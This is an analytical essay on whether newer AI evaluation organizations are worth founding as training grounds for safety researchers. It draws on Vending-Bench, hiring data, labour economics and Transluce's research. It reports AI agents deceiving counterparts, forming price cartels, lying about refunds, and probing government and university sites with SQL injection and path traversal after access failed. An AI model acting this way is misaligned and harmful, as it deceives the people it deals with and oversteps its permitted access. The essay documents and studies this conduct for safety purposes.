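# AI Evaluation Organizations as Training for New Safety Researchers

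## What evaluation organizations do and why their training role is in question

An AI evaluation organization is a body outside the AI companies whose main work is designing, running or reviewing tests of AI systems. The best known are METR, a nonprofit in the United States that started in 2022, and Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023. These organizations look for abilities and tendencies that could make an AI system dangerous. They mostly test systems from frontier developers, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models. Several governments soon set up institutes for the same purpose, and more nonprofits and companies followed from 2024 on. Whether the newcomers were worth founding is an open question. One defence, which puts little weight on their test results, is that they gave junior researchers a first job in AI safety, the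 field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and taught them how to do the work.

### A small evaluation from start to finish

Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* defines evaluations, or evals, as the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems. An evaluation project involves conceptual work, which is deciding what to measure and which experiment would give strong evidence about it, and execution, which is mostly coding, running models and writing up the results.

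Vending-Bench, a test from the small company Andon Labs, shows both. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) asked why language models, the systems behind chatbots, did well on short, difficult tasks but had not taken over much remote office work. Perhaps the models lost track of what they were doing on long jobs. To test this, they needed a job with easy steps that was hard only because it was long, so they chose running a vending machine. They also had a safety reason, since in many scenarios where AI does great harm, it first has to acquire money.

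The model begins with $500 in a simulated business and pays a daily fee of $2 for the machine. It works as an agent, meaning a program repeatedly prompts it for its next action and then carries that action out. It can search the web, keep notes, email suppliers and give instructions to a second AI, which stands in for the person or robot that would fill the machine and collect the cash. Another model writes the suppliers' replies using real information about them. A formula determines how many customers buy, based on the price, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and stops early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes cash in hand, cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

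Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no preparation did the same job for five hours and finished with $844. Two of the nine models averaged more than that: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. Four averaged less than the $500 they started with. Results varied widely between runs. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it had not, never stocked the machine, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept leaving its account. Such breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's working memory filled up. Five runs are too few to rank models with similar scores, and one person is a weak human baseline, but every model broke down in at least one run.

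### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Net worth measures a capability. An evaluation can also measure a tendency, which is what a system is inclined to do when it has the choice. Apollo Research distinguishes what a model "can" do from what it "wants" to do, and gives the example of a model that could create a pandemic virus but is aligned closely enough with human intentions never to do so.

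Vending-Bench came to measure both. Andon Labs built a harder version that covers a full simulated year and includes suppliers who act against the agent's interests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. It also built an Arena where several agents with one machine each compete, and the competition gave them opportunities to cheat. In its May 2026 post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reported that three earlier Claude models had, among other things, formed price cartels and lied about refunds. Claude Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, did so less often, and was also worse at business.

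Three months later the pattern reversed. Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival agents. In six Arena runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. A dollar score alone would not have revealed any of this behaviour. It is uncertain how far the behaviour would carry over to a real shop, because every complaint to the simulated management got the same automatic reply and led to no action. Apollo Research warns more generally that behavioural tests sample a small slice of the situations a model could meet, so they reduce uncertainty without removing it.

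### Testers inside and outside the companies

Frontier developers also test their own models, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Red Team. Red-teaming means searching hard for a behaviour to learn whether it can occur at all, whereas a benchmark such as Vending-Bench measures performance under fixed conditions so that researchers can compare models. Developers sometimes work with outside evaluators. In *Project Vend*, from June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

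Outside evaluators have to ask for the unreleased models and private company data that an in-house team works alongside, but they have no stake in a good result. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *The Launch of AVERI* (2026) that it makes no sense for companies to check their own safety. In practice, the separation is incomplete. For example, METR accepts no money from AI companies, but its research relies on using their models free of charge.

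An evaluator also differs from an auditor, who uses secure access to a company's private information to verify its claims and practices against a standard. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR never intended to claim it had audited anything.

### The founding years

METR began in 2022, according to Business Standard, as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. A 2022 job notice, *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, introduces it as a new team. Under the name ARC Evals, it tested whether a model could keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money and make copies of itself. Researchers set a task, such as installing a language model on a server, then ran the model's proposed actions one at a time and simulated the outcome of any that might do harm. For example, a researcher intercepted the model's emails and wrote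 the replies. The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps. On 19 September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would separate from ARC, and on 4 December it became METR, according to METR's list of updates. METR is the same organization under a new name, and it counts 2023 as its first full year of operation.

Apollo Research announced its founding by early June 2023, with a starting team of eight. It planned to focus on deception, meaning models that seem aligned but are not, and to study models' inner workings as well as their behaviour. ARC Evals covered a wider range of abilities in less depth. Apollo also hoped to become an external auditor of AI developers.

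The British government launched a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. It later renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, described in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States and Singapore also created national bodies around then, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. These institutes fit the definition of an evaluation organization, but a government's reasons for wanting one may not include training junior researchers.

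METR, Apollo Research and the British institute count as early organizations because they started before 2024. They entered a field with few established methods, and the doubt about added value is mainly about the organizations that came later. One of these is Transluce, an independent laboratory that builds open tools for understanding AI systems, which launched in October 2024 according to its later appeal for funds. Another is AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage co-founded in 2025 and launched on 15 January 2026, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported. AVERI fits the definition only loosely, because Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing normal and will run some pilot audits, but is not exactly an auditor itself.

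Harmony Intelligence and Andon Labs are borderline cases. In *Third-Party Evals*, Pour (2024) described Harmony Intelligence, which he co-founded, as one year old in October 2024, so it dates from late 2023. IntuitionLabs, a secondary source, dates Andon Labs to 2023 without giving a month, and Andon Labs did not release Vending-Bench until February 2025. Both companies are early by founding date, but they either started after METR's project or had their first widely used results long after it, so evidence about them doesn't fit neatly into either group.

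### Two meanings of saturation

Other simulated shops soon followed Vending-Bench. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which AI agents operate vending machines at several sites, lists five from 2026. Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each simulate one online store, Business Arena simulates a shop that sells across borders, E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four stores with a shared warehouse, and RetailBench simulates a supermarket.

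A list like this is weak evidence of research saturation, the point at which another organization adds few findings that existing ones would not have produced. The tests differ in what they record, and *AutoVend* examines how performance changes as the business grows, which a test with a single machine cannot do. Overlap can also be useful. Apollo Research wrote at its founding that a second team would be worth having even if it were otherwise no different from ARC Evals, because separate teams are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. Establishing research saturation would require estimating what the other testers, including universities and the developers themselves, would have found if the new organization had never existed.

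An individual benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them, as when every new model gets 98 out of 100 questions right. Vending-Bench has no maximum score, because an agent can always earn more, and it still separated the leading models in August 2026. A crowded subject can therefore contain benchmarks that are far from saturated.

The complaint that "evals are saturated" may be an argument for or against founding another organization, depending on which meaning the speaker has in mind. Once models master a test, somebody has to build a harder one, which creates new work for evaluators. For example, METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things that AI would probably be able to do at some point, but removed it because AI systems can now do it.

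### Why first jobs were scarce in 2023

People usually enter AI safety research by taking an introductory course, then a fellowship, then a first job. A fellowship is a fixed-term research training programme with a mentor, and MATS is a prominent one. Apollo Research's guide mentions other ways in, such as working as a research assistant, doing a doctorate, or choosing something to measure and starting work. ARC's evaluation project was already part of the usual route in the summer of 2022, when it took on three MATS fellows and an intern.

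The last step, getting hired, was the bottleneck because there were few employers, and they were small or only starting to recruit. In 2022 ARC's project advertised two posts, each beginning with a three-month trial, and told applicants that it was unsure about its longer-term hiring plans. Apollo Research had enough managers to take on more people in 2023, but it was $1.4 million short for its first year and intended to hire once it had closed the gap. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the British department responsible for AI had a single AI researcher in June 2023, and the institute needed about a year to assemble a technical team of more than 30. These figures do not show how many qualified people the employers turned away.

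By September 2026, METR had raised plenty of money but could not find enough researchers, Barnes told Business Insider, as Business Standard reported. A new organization helps if jobs are scarce, but if skilled people are scarce, it helps only when it trains more of them than it draws away from other employers.

### Two separate claims

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has argued that AI safety needs more organizations. People who defend the later evaluation organizations as training grounds usually claim that further evaluation findings were worth little, but that the people these organizations trained were worth the cost.

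The second claim is about training value, the later safety work that people do because an organization employed and taught them. An added researcher is someone who would not be working in AI safety without the organization or programme. If METR would have hired the same person a month later, the organization that hired them first has added no researcher, though it may have made them more skilled.

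Besides paying salaries, a new organization uses mentor capacity, the limited time experienced researchers have to supervise juniors. It takes some of that time from other research or other juniors. Ramp-up time is the time between starting a kind of work and making a first useful independent contribution. The longer it is, the more an organization spends on people who may leave before they contribute anything.

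An evaluation organization's research and its training can each be valuable without the other. Suppose an organization builds one more shop simulation and nobody learns anything new from it. If three of its staff came from ordinary software jobs and go on to do ten years of good safety research, the organization may well have been worth its cost. If its staff were all established safety researchers, or juniors with equivalent offers elsewhere, the training argument fails too. If the organization instead discovers a form of deception that everyone else had missed, the finding is valuable whoever made it, but it doesn't show whether the organization trained anyone well. The research would justify the money by itself, so the founders would hardly need the training argument even if it were true.

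The claims can still affect each other. Work that nobody needs may attract weaker mentors, and juniors would then learn less from it. But repeating known work is a normal way to learn research. Apollo Research's guide recommends reproducing or extending an existing result as a first project, and a beginner can learn a lot from an experiment even when the result is expected.

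## The argument that training justifies another organization

The fullest early statement of the training argument is Marius Hobbhahn's September 2023 post *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He had announced Apollo Research a few months earlier, and he warns readers that he is biased, since anyone who has just started an organization must believe there was a gap to fill. The post is about AI safety organizations in general. It mentions evaluations as one kind of research that was already useful but doesn't address whether a tenth evaluation organization would be worth as much as a second, so people who use his reasoning to defend the later organizations are extending it.

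### Hobbhahn's case

Hobbhahn conceded that a person with a good idea should normally join an existing organization, learn from its senior staff and build the project there. He thought 2023 was an exception because able people could not find positions. Apollo was hiring, and he estimated that its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organizations. MATS and the frontier developers were also rejecting people he thought someone should employ.

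He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many usable people as places. The low figure is for people who could contribute something meaningful within a month of starting work. The high figure is for people who could do so within half a year with decent mentoring. Most people in the larger group would therefore need training first, so the high figure depends on having enough mentors.

Hobbhahn had no solid method for this. He relied on impressions from his own and other people's hiring, and kept the underlying numbers private. Such impressions easily overcount, because ten employers may each count the same rejected applicant. Still, some people were going unused. One commenter under the post, a machine learning engineer who had led a team, had spent a year and a half on independent research while many safety teams turned him down. He later added that the post had led him to a good position.

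If nobody founded new organizations, these people could do independent research on a grant. But Hobbhahn thought that few people with families or established careers would take the risk, and that most people work better in a team. Otherwise they would stay in ordinary technology jobs, and some might join teams that make AI more capable. He concluded that the field would lose very little work to new organizations, even if more than half of them failed. The staff of a failed organization could look for work at another one, bringing their new skills. He also rejected the worry that small organizations would keep people from joining the frontier developers' safety teams that needed them, because employees are free to leave and the developers can offer more money, computing power and mentoring.

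Hobbhahn doubted that existing organizations would grow fast enough to hire all these people. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, compared with about 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo programme. Matching those numbers would require roughly thousandfold growth. He thought a handful of existing organizations might manage tenfold growth every four years, but that tenfold growth every two years would probably require new ones. The comparison with those projects is loose, because most Manhattan Project workers built and ran factories. The narrower point about growth has better support. A commenter who had talked to people at several safety organizations reported that large teams are harder to manage and change direction slowly, and that one project can damage the whole organization's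 reputation. Another commenter argued that new teams should sit inside existing organizations, because having many small ones creates more places where dangerous information can leak or groups can fall into conflict.

Hobbhahn's main example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory that had grown quickly, run short training programmes and then shrunk. Critics had questioned its output, but he replied that even on the least flattering view it had produced many talented safety researchers. He came closest to defending an organization whose findings add nothing when he said it was fine for a new group to spend a year or so repeating other people's work, because its members would build skills and later have ideas of their own.

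AI safety fellowships still turn away most applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS restated the case for new organizations in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), declaring a conflict of interest as a founder. He reported that applications to the MATS fellowship were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of applications per working researcher triples in three years. But applications are a poor measure of how many able people there are, since a programme can attract more applications simply by becoming better known.

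### What one more organization is worth

A simple sum separates the parts of the argument:

V = F + (N × W) − (M + T + O)

V is the value of the new organization to AI safety, in dollars. The other terms are:

- F, the value of findings that nobody else would have produced.
- N, the number of added researchers: staff who stay in AI safety, minus those who would have been in it anyway.
- W, the average value of an added researcher's later work, after subtracting what later employers pay for it.
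- M, the money that donors spend on the organization.
- T, the value of what its mentors would have done with the time they spend supervising.
- O, the value of the safety work that the rest of its staff would have done elsewhere during the same period.

Research saturation means F is close to zero, so N × W has to cover all the costs. Hobbhahn claims that the opportunity cost, O, is also close to zero because most of the staff would otherwise have done no safety work. O could be negative if an organization keeps somebody out of a job that makes AI more dangerous.

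N does not have to be a whole number. If a software engineer had an even chance of entering the field another way, hiring that engineer adds half a researcher. The sum also omits the benefit of helping people who would have entered anyway, who may enter earlier or better prepared. A donor could count that benefit as a fraction of an added researcher, though it is hard to measure.

W is an average, so it can overstate what the next person hired would add. Some people believe that a few researchers do most of the valuable work in AI safety, and that these researchers find jobs without help. If they are right, the next hire would add very little. Hobbhahn answers that the field should try more people because nobody can reliably pick out the best researchers in advance, and that strong researchers achieve more with a team. This answer supports trying more people, but it doesn't establish that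 the people employers rejected were as promising, on average, as the people they hired.

### A worked example

Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer a standard starter grant to groups of up to five people. Each person would get $100,000 to $300,000 for about a year, to cover salary, computing, food, office space and equipment. Elsewhere in the post he proposed $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months.

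Suppose an organization spends $200,000 per person, the middle of his yearly range, on five people for a year, then closes. The total cost is $1 million. Three of the five stay in AI safety and two return to other work. If two of the five would have entered the field anyway, the organization has added one researcher. If its findings are worthless, adding that researcher cost $1 million. If they are worth $700,000, the net cost was $300,000.

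| People who would have entered anyway | Added researchers | Cost of each if findings are worth nothing | Cost of each if findings are worth $700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $333,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | 0 | No researcher added | No researcher added |

The organization's budget, teaching and list of former staff are the same in all four rows. In each case, anyone who looked up its alumni would find three people in safety jobs and might call it a success. But the cost per added researcher triples between the first row and the third, and in the last row the organization adds no researchers. Nobody can observe the most important number in the calculation, because it depends on what people would have done if the organization had not existed.

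The table also leaves out T and O. Suppose that an outside researcher whose work is worth $400,000 a year spends a quarter of the year supervising the group, which costs the field $100,000. Suppose also that the two people who would have entered anyway would each have done $100,000 worth of safety work elsewhere that year. If the findings are worthless, the one added researcher now costs $1.3 million. People who would have entered anyway therefore weaken the case in two ways, since they add nothing to N and increase O.

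Whether $1.3 million is too much depends on W. If the added researcher works for ten years and each year's work is worth $200,000 more than the salary, the total is $2 million and the organization was worth funding. If the researcher leaves after four years, the total is $800,000, which is less than the organization cost. A donor who expects very powerful AI soon may also value research in later years less, which makes a long career a weaker justification.

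Even if V is positive, the money might be better spent on something other than a new organization. Ajeya Cotra, then responsible for technical AI safety grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied under Hobbhahn's post that seed money for new organizations often led to complications that academic research and career transition grants did not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to retrain or do a doctorate. Cotra also said that she was very uncertain about how to judge such proposals. Her caution partly reflected a shortage of time to assess them, as she was the only person there whose main job was funding technical safety research.

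### Who pays for skills that leave with the worker

Hobbhahn observed that employers in most industries know new staff contribute little for the first couple of months and treat that time as an investment. AI safety organizations could instead choose people who contributed from the first day, which was convenient for them but left people who needed training without a job. An older economic theory helps explain why an employer might avoid this investment even when the training is worthwhile.

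Gary Becker developed the theory of general and specific training in the 1960s and set it out in *Investment in Human Capital* (1994). General training makes a worker more productive at many employers, while specific training does so mainly at the employer that provides it. Most training is a mixture. A junior evaluator might learn general skills, such as designing an experiment, running an AI agent thousands of times and analysing noisy results, along with specific knowledge of how one organization's internal software works.

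Suppose that employers compete freely for workers. Once an evaluator has general skills, other employers will offer a wage that matches the evaluator's higher productivity. The organization that did the training has to pay the same or lose the person, so it keeps none of the gain. It will therefore provide general training only if the trainee bears the cost, usually through lower pay:

trainee's wage = what the trainee could produce without spending time on training − cost of training

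For example, if a new hire could produce work worth $150,000 a year, and training costs $60,000 in teaching and lost output, the wage during training would be $90,000. With specific training, the employer gets a share of the later gain and is willing to pay the same share of the cost. If the employer's share is half, the wage would be $120,000.

The American armed forces were Becker's example of an employer that does not follow this rule. They paid for much of their recruits' training, including in skills that were useful in civilian life, and then offered skilled people less than civilian employers did. As a result, they attracted plenty of people who wanted training but lost many of them once they were trained. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

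An evaluation nonprofit is in a similar position if it trains juniors on full pay and then cannot match a frontier developer's salary. Each departure is a loss to the nonprofit, but for a donor who cares about the whole field, the outcome depends on where the person goes. An evaluator who joins a developer's safety team still uses the training for safety work, while one who joins a team that makes models more capable may do nothing for safety or even set it back.

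Becker's theory does not by itself imply that a donor should pay for training. Workers own the skills they gain, so they have a reason to pay for training themselves by accepting low wages. He thought workers get too little training mainly because they lack information or cannot borrow, and he suggested loan insurance, subsidies and better information as remedies. A junior researcher paying rent in London or San Francisco may well need to borrow and be unable to.

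AI safety adds another reason, which lies outside Becker's model. If a researcher helps to prevent a disaster, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, and the researcher's salary will not reflect it. Someone who cared only about future earnings would pay for the training that led to the best-paid job, which might be building more powerful AI. A donor can fund training for the sake of the benefits that neither the worker nor the employer will receive.

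Some people care about more than earnings. A commenter under Hobbhahn's post, for example, offered to take a pay cut for a job in AI safety. Another asked why advertised salaries were so high if so many suitable people were available. In Becker's theory, trainee pay should fall when many people want training. One possible explanation for the high salaries is that employers were paying for skills that applicants already had, and offered little training to anyone else.

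Employers sometimes pay to teach general skills. In *Beyond Becker* (1999), Acemoglu and Pischke describe German apprenticeships, where firms follow a set curriculum and apprentices take an outside examination. In 1991 an apprentice cost a firm about 18,000 marks a year, net of the value of the apprentice's work. The net cost was about 6,000 marks without the pay of part-time trainers, whom the firm would probably have employed anyway. American temporary employment agencies also taught computer skills to workers who were free to leave.

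Acemoglu and Pischke explain this by dropping the assumption of free competition. Changing jobs takes effort, and other employers often cannot tell what a person has learned. If training raises a worker's output by $50,000 a year but the worker's pay by only $30,000, the employer gains $20,000 for every year the worker stays. The gap between output and pay has to grow with training, because an employer who underpaid everyone by the same amount would have no reason to train anybody.

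This weakens the claim that evaluation organizations would never train juniors without donors, but there is still a case for a subsidy. *Training and Innovation in an Imperfect Labour Market* (Acemoglu, 1997) showed that when competition is imperfect, later employers also gain from hiring a skilled person. The employer that does the training ignores their gain, so it provides too little training. In AI safety, those later employers might include METR, a government institute or a university.

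A training subsidy is hard to monitor because much of what a junior learns comes from advice and practice, which an outsider can hardly see. Acemoglu and Pischke warn that if a donor cannot check the training at all, the employer will provide only as much as it would have provided anyway and keep the money. An evaluation organization could take a grant for training and have its juniors spend the year running other people's experiments. German firms face outside examinations and elected staff councils that monitor apprenticeships. AI safety has no comparable system, so a donor who wants training value would have to check details such as who supervises each junior and who chooses the research questions.

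### When mentors are the scarce input

Hiring managers told MATS Research in late 2025 that technical organizations, even those with money, lacked senior people to supervise juniors. If that is right, another organization may only move mentors from one place to another. Suppose a senior evaluator who supervises three juniors at METR leaves to start a new organization and supervises three juniors there. The new organization has three trainees, but the field trains no more people than before and has to pay for a second office.

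Hobbhahn agreed in 2023 that mentoring was a huge bottleneck. But he argued that every senior researcher was once a junior, and that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors because they had managed people in other jobs or had good research judgement. He also thought that the developers employed many capable mentors who did little mentoring. New organizations would create places where people could mentor and learn to mentor.

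Whether a new organization increases the field's mentor capacity depends on what its mentors were doing before. A researcher who supervised nobody at a developer and takes on three juniors at a new organization does increase it, but gives up their earlier research. Hobbhahn also says, however, that such researchers already have good colleagues, high pay and plenty of computing power, and that mentoring lots of newcomers doesn't look exciting to them. A new organization will therefore often depend on mentors who are new to the role. They add capacity too, but some of their juniors will get worse advice, and the juniors will need time before they can supervise anyone. Hobbhahn's reply is more convincing for a donor who is willing to wait several years than for one who wants more researchers now.

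### When good research plans are scarce

Another objection is that the field lacks research agendas (plans for a connected series of studies) and people able to lead them, so new staff would have nothing worthwhile to do. Hobbhahn thinks people can learn to lead research. He knew many who had never done it but whom he trusted to run an agenda for three to ten people. Until they had their own agenda, they could reproduce published work, extend somebody else's agenda or ask established organizations for spare projects.

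He estimates that this phase could last a year or so, as long as his starter grant. The first grant might therefore pay for almost nothing except training, and the group could run out of money just as its members began to have ideas of their own. A donor who accepts the argument should either consider the training alone worth the first grant or be ready to pay for a second year.

Kidd disputes the objection itself. He lists several agendas that he thinks could absorb many more people, including AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. If ideas really are the bottleneck, he would fund contests and programmes to find new ones. He also doubts that growth would ruin the field's quality, because fellowships and funders can keep their standards high. Even if average quality fell, total output could rise. If 100 researchers each produce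 one unit of useful work a year, they produce 100 units, while 150 who average 0.8 produce 120.

That calculation assumes that the extra 50 people don't slow down the first 100. If supervising them and reviewing their work takes enough of the experienced researchers' time, the total could fall. Kidd's list also covers much more than evaluations. It supports founding organizations to work on neglected agendas, but gives little support for founding another one that builds tests similar to existing ones.

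### When the research is weak

Poor research can also mean poor training, in which case F and W are both low. Suppose training one more researcher costs $1 million and the researcher's later work would normally be worth $1.5 million. If weak training halves that value, a gain of $500,000 becomes a loss of $250,000.

The reply is that unoriginal research can still be done well. A junior researcher who carefully repeats a published evaluation can find mistakes by comparing the result with the original, which is harder when nobody knows the right answer. But repetition gives little practice in choosing a question, and someone who has only carried out other people's plans is not yet ready to lead research. An organization that repeats known work may train beginners well for a year, but probably not for five, and one that does careless work trains them poorly from the start.

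Hobbhahn thought Redwood Research trained good people, but he also considered some of its research important, in particular a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network. Its example therefore can't show whether training alone justifies an organization. He gives no example of an organization that did poor research and still trained people well, and he doesn't say how many of Redwood's staff would have entered AI safety without it.

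### When the first job decides the next ones

Evaluations are attractive to beginners because they can produce a visible result in a few months. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this kind of advantage misdirects the field. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue and a human judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has made progress on something, but can hardly measure whether it matters. As this happens with many newcomers, the field fills with people who work on easy problems.

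Wentworth adds that people turn away from hard problems of their own accord, because they see no place to start, and then find reasons why the easier problem is useful. He doubts that short training can help. He thinks that progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of someone with a physics PhD, and that nothing can replace years of technical study.

If Wentworth is right, an evaluation organization could add researchers and still do little good, because W would be small for each of them. But he assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and points to other posts for the argument. He also allows that the easy problems could be the right ones. One reviewer replied under the post that much of what Wentworth criticizes is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS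 fellows. Another reviewer found his account of how newcomers drift towards easy problems insightful, but thought people can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

Even a reader who rejects Wentworth's view of the field might worry that researchers will find it hard to change direction after their first job. Evidence from universities suggests that changing direction sets people back even at the start of a career, before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined doctoral admissions and found that applicants switching disciplines were at a disadvantage. Those who switched and enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact.

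Moving from evaluations to another part of AI safety is a smaller step than moving between academic disciplines, so the penalty is probably smaller. In the same study, a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission, although the evidence is only suggestive. If something similar holds within AI safety, a junior evaluator whose mentor also publishes on the inner workings of models would find it easier to move to another area than one whose colleagues only build benchmarks.

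## What the later organizations found

The record gives reasons to think that at least one of the later organizations produced valuable findings, although people who defend these organizations as training grounds often concede that their findings were worth little.

### How many organizations there are

A public list of technical AI safety organizations from September 2025 has 70 entries and about 645 full-time staff. Its compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Each organization gets a single category. Only METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, are in the "evals" category. They had about 100 staff, or 15% of the total. None of the 20 listed organizations founded in 2024 or 2025, which had 107 staff in total, is in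 that category.

The list shows no new evaluation organizations in those two years, but it gives each organization only one category, which hides those that test models and also do something else. It puts Transluce under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It puts Palisade Research and Gray Swan AI under AI security, although the policy writer Anton Leicht calls Gray Swan a for-profit evaluation company in *The AI Eval Political Economy*.

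| Organization | Founding year on the list | Category on the list | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | 2023 | Evals | 50 |
| METR | 2023 | Evals | 31 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Evals | 19 |
| Transluce | 2024 | Interpretability | 15 |
| Palisade Research | 2024 | AI security | 6 |
| Gray Swan AI | 2024 | AI security | 3 |

This wider count included 124 people, about a fifth of whom worked at later organizations. Not all of them did evaluations, so that share may be too high. But the list leaves out the testing companies Andon Labs, Harmony Intelligence, EquiStamp and Irregular. It also includes only current staff, so it can't be used to measure how fast METR or Apollo Research grew.

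AVERI is missing too. Brundage named six colleagues when he launched it in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff for two years. The full $13 million would be about $464,000 per person per year, well above the $100,000 to $300,000 in Hobbhahn's starter grant.

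Transluce is the largest of the later organizations in the table, and it only just fits the definition of an evaluation organization. By November 2026, its *Research* page listed 29 items. Ten were evaluations, five were investigations of incidents involving AI agents, and 11 were about training AI models to oversee other models.

### A public log of rogue agents

Transluce's most widely used finding probably comes from its September 2026 report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). Urlquery.net is a security service that scans web addresses for its users and publishes records of many of the scans. The researchers searched these records and identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. The agents seemed to be using the service to reach pages they could not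 open themselves.

Most of the agents were apparently doing ordinary research. On 6 March, for example, an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a plain request failed, it tried a website that extracts the text of other pages. That failed too, so it wrote a small program and hid the code inside a web address. Thousands of requests used the same technique from mid-April.

Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes three cases in which agents that could not get their data tried to break in. In late May, agents failed to retrieve a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library and sent seven probes for weaknesses. Some probes used SQL injection, which hides database commands inside an ordinary request. Others used path traversal, which requests files outside a site's shared folders. A few days later, agents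 sent 12 requests with attempted exploits to Data USA, a public statistics site. In June, agents encountered anti-bot measures at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, moved to a server that was not meant for the public, and used it to download a public file. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any exploit worked, but they couldn't rule it out because the public records are incomplete.

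OpenAI had already confirmed that an earlier swarm of agents was its own. Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts to that swarm because the targets, tactics and timing matched. OpenAI acknowledged some of the activity and said it was reviewing incidents. On the day the report came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into government websites. Thirteen days earlier, OpenAI had told Services Australia, a government agency, about one breach, so Transluce deserves little credit for the announcement.

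Other reactions are easier to trace to Transluce. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described failed attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada. OpenAI said it was investigating and had briefed Canadian officials, according to 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on Reuters. Another researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, used data released by Transluce to show that OpenAI's agents had accessed a United Nations trade site more than 16,000 times and bypassed a filter designed to keep them out. Infobae's *Agentes de OpenAI escanearon un sitio de la ONU* (2026) reported that OpenAI then contacted the UN to offer an explanation.

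None of this work required a large staff. Four of the first report's nine authors worked at Transluce, as did three of the second report's 11. The others included people from MIT and the companies Corridor and AIUC. Volunteers wrote at least three of Transluce's five incident reports, including one about agents running on Chinese models and on Grok 4.5. An organization can apparently give people useful research experience without hiring them, for much less than the cost of a salary.

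### A tool that other evaluators use

Transluce's other main contribution is Docent, a program that uses AI to search through the long records that agents leave behind. According to Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, more than 25 organizations have used it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic's pre-release safety analysis of Claude 4 also involved Docent. The usage figure comes from a fundraising appeal, but Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, called Docent influential in a comment on the appeal.

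A February 2026 example shows what Docent can add to a benchmark score. Terminal-Bench tests models on complex tasks that they carry out by typing commands to a computer. On its public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce reran the test and found a gap of 11.4 points. It then used Docent to compare runs where one model failed a task with runs where the other succeeded at it.

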